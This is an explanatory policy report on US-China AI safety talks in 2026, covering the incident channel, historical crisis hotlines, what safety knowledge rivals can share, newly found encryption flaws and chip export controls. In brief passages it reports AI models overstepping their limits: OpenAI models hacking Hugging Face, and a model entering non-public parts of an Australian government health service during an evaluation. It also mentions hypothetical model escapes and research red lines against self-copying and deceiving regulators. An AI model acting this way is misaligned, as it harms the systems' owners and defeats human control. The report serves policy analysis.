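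The substance is almost identical, and the difference in names may only be a courtesy to Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. Elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability, so an official could conclude that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and did not need reporting. Nothing suggests that either government wants this reading. But the White House announced that Xi had accepted the new term, and Beijing kept using the old one. If the two governments can leave a summit with different understandings of a name, they could also leave one with different understandings of what counts as a serious accident.

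### Shenzhen, November 2026

Both sides made known what they wanted from the next round of talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

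The Chinese aims appeared in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"). The account, Yuyuan Tantian, is linked to China's state broadcaster. It cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account listed three directions for the talks:

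- The two sides should agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what makes a risk "major" and which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.
- They should give China a full part in discussions of AI, and let more countries be heard.

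Both agendas cover incidents, but the Chinese one is more demanding on this point, since Bessent had not publicly proposed any penalty for staying silent about them. Only the American agenda gave prominence to testing before release. This is a little surprising, because Trump had been telling audiences that he rejected guardrails, while China already requires developers of public AI services to undergo security assessments.

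Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC that both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

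No public record shows that the promised November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen gathering opened, neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue. Bessent listed the trip's achievements on CNBC on 20 November and praised the understanding on military AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) included no comment from him about a round of the dialogue. Four days later, a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for November.

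Officials may have met on the sidelines in Shenzhen without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round. Counting that conversation would be a stretch. Nobody in it defined "minimum", so it is very unlikely to have settled which incidents to report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who could make an agreement work?

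Asia Society's explanation for this slow progress is what it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries the people who know how to test frontier models have little power, and the people with power do not know how to test them. Agreeing on a threshold for dangerous behaviour takes both. The paper goes through the governments agency by agency, and its findings come to roughly this:

| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
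|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| CAISI | The government's largest store of expertise in testing frontier models | Power over releases, since companies take part voluntarily |
| National Security Agency | Classified cyber expertise and great political weight | A natural place in diplomacy, being an intelligence agency |
| National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber defence and a large part in drafting the June 2026 order on AI | A remit beyond cybersecurity |
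| Energy Department | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024 | Responsibility for most other AI risks |
| Treasury | Bessent's access to Trump and his lead in the trade talks | A large staff or much experience of AI policy |
| State Department | Arms-control diplomacy | Control over commercial models |
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration | Power to clear public AI services for release | A specialised evaluator of frontier risks |
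| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and growing influence over AI | Technical expertise in model safety |
| Foreign ministry | The job of representing China in AI talks abroad | Technical staff, rank and budget |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and other trade tools | The last word in sensitive cases |
| Security ministries | Intelligence and cyber policing | A visible role in international talks |
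| People's Liberation Army | Its own means of tracking frontier AI | Any duty to follow the diplomats |
| CnAISDA | Links to leading researchers and laboratories | Government authority or a testing programme of its own |

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that represents China in safety exchanges. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not, so CAISI has no exact Chinese counterpart. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations, though its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British came out in July.

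An executive order that Trump signed in June was meant to make the American side more organized. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, so that security agencies and CAISI can measure its hacking ability. The benchmark used to decide which models qualify is classified, because publishing it might reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace. The secrecy is a sensible precaution, but it creates a problem for talks with China, because the Chinese want to begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk, and part of the American answer is now secret.

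The bureaucratic gap is a separate obstacle from mistrust. Even if the two governments trusted each other completely, they would still have to decide whose engineers should meet and who could act on what the engineers found. Asia Society calls mistrust and competition fundamental, but uses the gap to explain why cooperation may fail even when leaders want it. It expects the work to take at least one or two years.

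The gap may matter less than the paper suggests, since it is a bigger obstacle to joint restraint than to sharing information. CAISI tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AISI, though it has no more authority when it works with Britain than when it deals with China. Evidently an agency can exchange findings with a trusted partner even if it can't block a release. But to promise that American companies would hold a model back, CAISI would need that power or the support of someone who has it.

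Some of the unfinished work also needs no technical expertise. Two governments can name duty officers and exchange telephone numbers without knowing how to evaluate a neural network. If they have done so since September, they have not announced it. Leaders' lack of interest would explain the delay at least as well as a lack of capacity, and Trump's speeches suggest such a lack of interest. Governments can build institutions quickly when they want to, as Britain did when it set up its AI Safety Institute within a few months in 2023.

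### What the incident channel leaves open

The two governments have agreed that there should be a channel for sharing news of incidents involving AI. Bessent added in November that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes and Berkowitz both noted that this leaves much open, including what counts as an "incident".

If a model escapes from a laboratory's test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, nobody may be harmed, but the event may be the best early warning anyone will get. Criminals in a third country could also use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. In September Bessent wanted protocols that covered non-state groups, which would include this case. His November wording, about each side's own models, may cover it too, but Beijing could hardly give warning of such an attack,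 because once a model's weights are public, neither the Chinese government nor the developer can see who is running it.

It is also unclear who would answer a call. A president can calm a crisis but would need an engineer to explain how a model got out, and engineers have no authority to make promises. The US Treasury negotiated the channel but does not normally handle cyberattacks. China's commerce and foreign ministries would need information from security agencies they do not control.

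The most awkward decision is how much to disclose. The other side could do little with a warning unless it described what the model had done and how to stop it, but those details would reveal something about the sender's capabilities. Neither government has said what the recipient should do next, or whether it could share the warning with its companies or other countries.

According to an EconoTimes summary, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack. Abiri argued that a notification channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

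### Crisis lines that worked, and some that did not

LaRoche pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one important message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his urgent reports by commercial telegraph, and a bicycle messenger collected them. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened that August.

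The "red telephone" was a teleprinter. Written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before answering. Operators staffed both ends around the clock and sent test messages every hour, so they would quickly notice a fault. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Middle East war of June 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

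The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a smaller danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, which had led to several collisions. The agreement barred captains from actions such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and it required the two navies to meet every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, though better relations in the early 1970s probably helped. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement survived much worse relations in the 1980s, perhaps because naval officers ran it and their own crews benefited.

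The United States has had less success with crisis lines to China. A hotline between the two presidents was about three years old when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over a line set up for such incidents. Beijing refused, and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

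The equipment was not to blame in either case. In 2001 Chinese leaders probably wanted to find out what had happened and settle on a position before anyone spoke for them. They also had a more principled objection to American ideas about crisis management, because Chinese officers have long suspected that safety arrangements would make American ships and planes more comfortable operating close to China's coast, when Beijing would prefer them to leave. Promising always to answer would also prevent Beijing from using silence to show anger.

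These cases suggest what the AI channel would need. Using the Soviet arrangements was never a political gesture because it was routine, with hourly tests of the hotline and annual meetings under the 1972 agreement. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point in the title of their article, which calls for a "habit of talking". The 1972 agreement also specified in advance which acts were dangerous, so officers knew what to avoid. The AI channel so far has neither a published routine nor a list of dangerous acts. At the September summit the two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so they evidently think the older lines need improvement too.

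AI accidents can be harder to report than collisions. After a collision, both governments know that something has happened and roughly where. After an intrusion by an AI model, the victim may not know whose model it was, and the government of the country it came from may not know that anything happened. Private companies own almost all frontier models, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union owned their missiles and warships. In the United States, these companies' testing arrangements with CAISI are voluntary, as Asia Society observes.

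### Would anyone have called about Hugging Face?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers share open AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, described the defence to the UN Security Council in September, according to Roytburg. His team first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China to fight off the intrusion.

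The intrusion is close to what Bessent meant in September by runaway agents, and he mentioned it in the same interview. He held OpenAI's management responsible, rather than "a bunch of agents", and added that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. This emphasis on corporate responsibility was in keeping with Trump's remark about the Department of Justice. Both companies were American, and there is no public sign that the models damaged anything in China, so Washington would probably not have used the channel if it had existed that summer.

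Beijing would have had some reason to want a warning. Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, and an intruder there might have been able to tamper with files that people download worldwide. The terms listed by Yuyuan Tantian would also have required a report, since they cover models that escape or run out of control and do not mention where the damage occurs.

Beijing seems less likely to have reported the same thing about a Chinese company. If that company's model broke into another Chinese firm, the incident would embarrass the regulators who had cleared the model and reveal something to the Americans about what Chinese laboratories could do. The security ministries would probably learn of it before the diplomats did and have little reason to pass it on. China gives nothing up by demanding strict reporting while it has nothing to report, so the Chinese list is weak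 evidence of what China would do.

Another case from 2026 would test the channel better because it crossed a border. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally and could treat this as an accident. If the service had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing would have found an American model inside a government system, and American intelligence would have been an obvious suspect.

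A warning might help, but only if Beijing had reason to believe it. Suppose the investigators think an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect Washington to send a notice after 80% of accidents and the same notice, as a cover story, after 40% of attacks. Receiving a notice would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 33%, while receiving none would raise it to 75%. Having a channel could therefore make the misunderstanding worse if OpenAI took a week to tell the government about a real accident, because the silence would seem suspicious.

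If Washington were just as likely to send a notice after an attack as after an accident, Beijing could not use the notice to work out which had happened. A notice is more convincing when it includes details that an attacker would want to hide, such as which accounts the model is using and how to shut it out. Those details would also help Chinese engineers work out what the model could do.

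## What safety knowledge can rivals share?

American and Chinese engineers each know things about making AI safer that the other side could use. Much of this knowledge would also help the other side build stronger models. A government that shares it reduces the chance of an accident abroad but may also make its rival more capable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that also makes models more useful. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This made models less likely to give harmful answers, and it also turned rambling text predictors into assistants that companies could sell. Safety testing can have the same side effect. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers must first get its best performance out of it, and one way is to tell it to "think step by step". Bucknall,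 Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that this instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and that some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions.

A safety finding can strengthen a rival even if it gives the rival's models no new abilities, because it can make them reliable enough to use. A commander has good reason to keep a model away from weapons if its behavior is unpredictable, but may lose that reason once a shared technique makes the model predictable.

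Suppose a technique would cut the chance of a disaster in a rival's laboratories from 10% to 6%. If the disaster would do 20 points of harm to the state sharing the technique, sharing prevents 0.8 points of harm on average. Suppose the technique also lets the rival gain 1 point, and the sharing state counts half of any gain by its rival as its own loss. It then loses 0.5 points, which is less than the harm prevented, so it should share. A state that expects the disaster to do only 5 points of harm would prevent just 0.2 points by sharing, so it should keep the technique to itself. Two officials who disagree only about how harmful a disaster would be can therefore disagree about whether to share the same technique.

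### The risks of sharing, by kind of knowledge

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that a state runs when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It may help the rival more than the state that shares.
- It may reveal secrets about something other than AI. Nobody can estimate how badly an AI-assisted attack would damage a country's networks without knowing a good deal about those networks.
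- It may give the partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides write together.

They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. The table below applies their four risks to a slightly different list. They discuss evaluation methods and verification tools at length, but say much less about alignment techniques (ways of making a model do what its developers intend) or the results of dangerous-capability tests. The rows on those two topics therefore extend their reasoning.

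| Knowledge | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Slightly, if developers chase the score | Yes, if they include ways to draw out a model's best performance | Likely for hacking, unlikely for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint tests |
| Verification tools | Rarely | Rarely, if they only confirm what both sides know | Possible, about chips and data-centre security | Yes, through a hidden backdoor |
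| Alignment techniques | Often | Yes, if the rival has struggled to control its models | Seldom | Low for a published method |
| Dangerous-capability results | Slightly, by showing what is possible | Yes, if they explain how the model succeeded | Likely | High if they include working attacks |

A government can share some parts of an evaluation and keep others secret. The software that runs the tests reveals little. In a pilot exercise, the international network of national AI safety institutes used two such packages, Inspect, built by Britain's AISI, and Project Moonshot, built by a Singaporean foundation. Test questions that check whether a model invents facts are also fairly harmless to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon is riskier to share, because anyone trying to give a model that ability could use the scores to measure progress.

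Verification tools let one side confirm a claim the other has made, such as how much compute a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues consider these tools suitable for rivals largely because confirming a claim is a narrower task than finding out what a model can do. They worry most that a state might help write a tool and leave itself a way to fake compliance, so they suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

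Alignment techniques vary too much for a single rule on sharing to be useful. A better way of making models follow instructions improves the product, so any company would want it. A way of stopping a model from copying itself without permission has less commercial value, and Bucknall and colleagues mention it as something a state could share if it revealed nothing sensitive. They also see less risk in jointly testing the systems that monitor AI than in jointly testing the AI. But a developer with a reliable monitor can deploy a riskier model, so even this help may strengthen a rival.

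Whether rivals can safely share dangerous-capability results depends mostly on the level of detail. The British and American report on Kimi K3 included the best American models' scores at exploiting browser flaws. Chinese engineers can learn from such scores what is possible, but not how to do it. The working attacks would be far more useful to both those engineers and criminals.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that avoiding technical cooperation and discussing risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead may be safer. Bucknall and colleagues also favor protocols, because protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. For the same reason, a protocol can't solve a problem that neither side has solved. It can settle definitions, though, and the two governments badly need a shared definition of a reportable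 AI incident.

### How the United States shared its nuclear locks

A permissive action link prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these devices with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as unilateral sharing, in which the leader helps because helping serves its own interest. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed Americans and started a war that neither government wanted.

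American officials could share the designs of the early devices because they were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers could then build their own.

The case shows that a state can make a rival's most dangerous technology safer in the middle of an arms race. It is less encouraging for AI because much of what makes a model safe comes from the same training that makes it useful, whereas a lock is a separate part that adds nothing to a bomb's power. The closest AI equivalents to the lock are probably safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring software, rules on who can authorize an action, and protection against theft of the model's weights. To protect weights, Bucknall and colleagues propose common technical standards that each country would implement in its own way, as countries already do with encryption.

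Even the nuclear locks may have given the Soviet Union some military benefit, since a government that trusts its locks can more safely spread its weapons widely. American officials evidently thought the exchange worthwhile anyway. RAND also concludes from the case that past contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. If so, cutting off harmless exchanges now could make urgent ones harder later.

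### What the two countries' documents have in common

Rivals will find it easier to exchange research if they agree on what the problems are. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, technical standards and company papers. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people.

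Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or remedy they discussed. Two of them then independently rated the overlap on each topic and discussed their disagreements. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently different people applied the labels, so the ratings are informed judgements.

The documents overlapped strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the AI they are using. There was also strong agreement that AI can itself be used for safety, and that governments should bring companies, academics and others together. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model fail). It was weak on privacy, liability and the disclosure of information.

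Some of the moderate agreement looks weaker in detail. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but it classified this as a content security issue, along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order on AI was concerned with how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to answer and still have the knowledge that worried the Americans. One draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about models copying themselves or escaping human control, and much more in the American ones.

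Much of the American half of the comparison is out of date, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since revoked. Chinese negotiators put loss of control near the top of their list for the November 2026 talks, which suggests that Chinese interest in it has grown. The two countries' shared concerns may therefore have changed in content more than they have declined in number.

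The study is a guide to what the two countries could discuss, but it was not designed to find out what they could safely share. Agreement was strongest on subjects where a rival would have little to gain. Disclosure was among the topics with the weakest agreement, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to exchange safety findings.

### Why less gets through than could

American companies already suspect Chinese ones of taking knowledge without permission through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so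 the dispute is about permission. Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from copying.

A copied model may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards, but defences against copying can hinder safety research. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models from users since it released o1 in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Researchers outside the company want to read that reasoning because it may show a model planning to deceive someone.

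In 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A rule based on nationality is a blunt way to keep a model from a rival government because, unless it makes exceptions, it also excludes researchers from allied countries who might find faults in the model, and foreign engineers at American companies.

The US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, on its Entity List in March 2025, citing support for China's military. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American technology to anyone on that list. The listing does not forbid conversation or reading published papers, but Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check possible partners against such lists. A cautious researcher may well decide against writing a joint paper.

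Listing the academy is awkward for anyone who wants more contact on safety. Its researchers had helped to launch CnAISDA, the Chinese network for safety exchanges, only a month earlier, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li. The American concern about military work and the academy's interest in safety could both be real.

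CnAISDA's structure also makes cooperation difficult. Li cites a description of it as a "loose coalition" and notes that two of its members have direct government ties. Those ties make Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese partner's opinion is independent, yet the network has no authority to commit the Chinese government to anything. A foreign agency that wants to compare test results may have to deal with each member separately.

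China is also outside the international network of national institutes whose members test models together. In December 2025 that network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Admitting China would not oblige members to share secrets with it, and Chinese testers could learn a lot from comparing methods on harmless questions. But the existing members might become more guarded with each other if China joined.

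CAISI's public evaluations had offered a way around these obstacles, because anyone in China could read them. The reported pause in their publication largely removed that option. No public evidence shows that rivalry with China caused the pause, and disputes within Washington over AI policy could have caused it just as easily.

### What still gets through

Private meetings have been more durable than official ones. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Li points out that private foundations pay for the talks, so the talks did not depend on who was president. Participants have written a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms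 side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. The glossary could help the two governments, which cannot agree on what to call their own dialogue.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. Scientists from China and the West met five times between October 2023 and early 2026, in Britain, China and Italy. In their first statement, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human help and deceiving regulators. The statements are not binding, but they show that senior scientists in both countries can agree on fairly specific dangers, which the officials who met in Shenzhen had not managed to do in public.

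Rivals can also share written assessments easily. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began with an interim edition in May 2024 that involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. The report reviews existing research, so contributors can take part while disclosing little new information. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

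Ordinary scientific publishing probably spreads more knowledge than any of these meetings. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. Most American safety papers, though, have no foreign co-author. Open-weight models add to the exchange unevenly, because American testers can download a leading Chinese model and study it for as long as they like, but Chinese testers can't do that with the best American models.

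Li argues that research cooperation has "intensified" while cooperation between governments has collapsed, partly because the technical risks are shared and nobody gains by leaving them unaddressed. Even if the risks are shared, the example of human feedback shows that the knowledge needed to reduce them can still give one side an advantage. Li's evidence also consists largely of meetings, signatures and joint documents, which show that people have kept talking but are weaker evidence that any laboratory in either country has changed what it does. Li concedes that the results seldom reach policymakers in Washington, where the people who attend these dialogues rarely mix with those who advise Congress on AI.

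Specialists in Beijing have similar views on where governments should start. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wants the two countries to support joint discussions of evaluations and safety testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thinks nuclear and other strategic systems are too sensitive for much openness soon, and would begin with ways to classify and assess non-military risks. This is close to RAND's advice, although Chinese and American specialists would probably disagree about which civilian subjects are harmless.

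### The encryption flaws of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. News of the discovery had spread in stages:

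| When | Who was told | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| In recent months, on dates the companies are withholding | The US government | The weaknesses, directly from the companies |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery, from its American partner through classified channels |
| 2 December | The public | That AI companies had found problems with some encryption now in use |
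| 5 December | The public | That Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries |

On 2 December, the American agencies named no algorithms and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day. On 3 December, the British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

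As of 5 December, it was not publicly known whether anyone had told the Chinese government privately. If nobody had, Chinese officials found out on 2 December with everyone else. The incident channel agreed in September might not have covered the news, since a laboratory discovery is neither an accident nor an attack.

The secrecy extended well beyond China. Soghoian's (2026) understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, is that specialists who know the details have sworn to keep them secret. Academic cryptographers have also said little. The result was a confusing week. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) described the problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries.

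The companies published the remedy but withheld the flaw. This resembles the sharing of nuclear locks, because people can follow the advice without knowing the secret behind it. A Chinese bank that switches to sound post-quantum encryption gets the same protection as an American bank that does so. Naming the algorithms would have helped everyone decide what to replace first, but it would also have helped attackers work out where to look.

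The advice may be harder to follow in China, which is still choosing its own post-quantum standards. It published 119 proposals in September 2026 for researchers around the world to test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Until it chooses, Chinese organisations would have to wait or use foreign standards, which the government may not trust.

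American intelligence agencies also have a reason to tell Beijing nothing more. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". His remark suggests that a government might be able to exploit the flaws, which would be most valuable against a rival that did not know which of its systems were exposed.

Telling China the details now would be dangerous, even if the American government wanted Chinese networks to be safe. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Until then, anyone who learned the method could use it against whoever had not finished. The case for sharing gets stronger as the old encryption is replaced, but by that time China may have found the flaws itself.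 The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing such research. If a Chinese laboratory finds the next flaw first, the American government will want to be told about it, but will have set a poor example by withholding this one.

That same week, researchers shared flaws much more freely when the encryption was still experimental. Researchers at universities in Finland and China published 556 security findings on China's draft standards, AsiaOne reported. Chinese AI models helped with 63 of the findings, and the researchers rated 25 of those critical. The Shanghai AI Laboratory found weaknesses in three of the proposals and told their designers. Nobody has to protect real data with the drafts yet, so publishing a flaw does little harm beyond reducing the designers' chances in the competition.

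## How do disputes over chips and minerals affect cooperation?

Chips and minerals are easier to withhold than knowledge, because a government can stop them at the border. It does so with export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. The United States has used such controls to limit China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and China has responded with controls on minerals. In November 2025 both sides suspended some of these measures under a trade truce. The officials who manage the truce also run the talks on AI, so a dispute over chips can easily disrupt discussions of safety.

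| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| August 2023 | | Requires licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tightens the chip rules | |
| December 2024 | Adds 140 organisations to its Entity List | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| January 2025 | Issues a worldwide licensing rule, which it never enforces | |
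| April 2025 | | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies | Adds five rare earths, and foreign goods made with Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the October rules and the December 2024 ban |
| January 2026 | Begins to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of compute abroad | Extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

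### The American controls

The first rule required licences to send China the most advanced chips, computers containing them, and goods for supercomputers or chip factories, according to Converge Digest. It also covered many foreign chips, because almost every advanced chip depends on American software or machinery at some stage. One aim was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

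A chip needed a licence if it exceeded certain performance thresholds, and companies soon found ways to stay below them. The 2022 rule relied heavily on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Chinese developers could also link large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. The October 2023 update closed some of these gaps but, according to CNAS (2023), left access to cloud computing unresolved.

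US export controls had a gap because a Chinese company could train a model on a restricted chip without owning it. The speech-recognition company iFlytek rented time on Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. This was legal because the US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

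In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some AI models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months.

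In January 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened one of its controls on chip sales to China. It had normally refused to license chips as good as the H200, Nvidia's second-best line, but under a new rule (Federal Register, 2026) it judges each application separately. The seller must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and it may ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The seller must also list any remote users in China, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

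The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 16 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented compute. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other places under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. The threshold is a score of 12 million, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. Around 760 of them therefore reach the threshold,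 enough for serious research but far too few to train a frontier model quickly.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the shipments are reported. A Malaysian company building a data centre may therefore need a licence for chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

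Under two exceptions, Chinese companies can still use foreign data centres for systems that recommend videos or products, and can still rent compute inside the United States (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). The November rule's legal basis may be open to challenge. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, partly because many people thought it lacked that power (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The rule works around this by controlling the chips instead of the rental.

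### The Chinese controls

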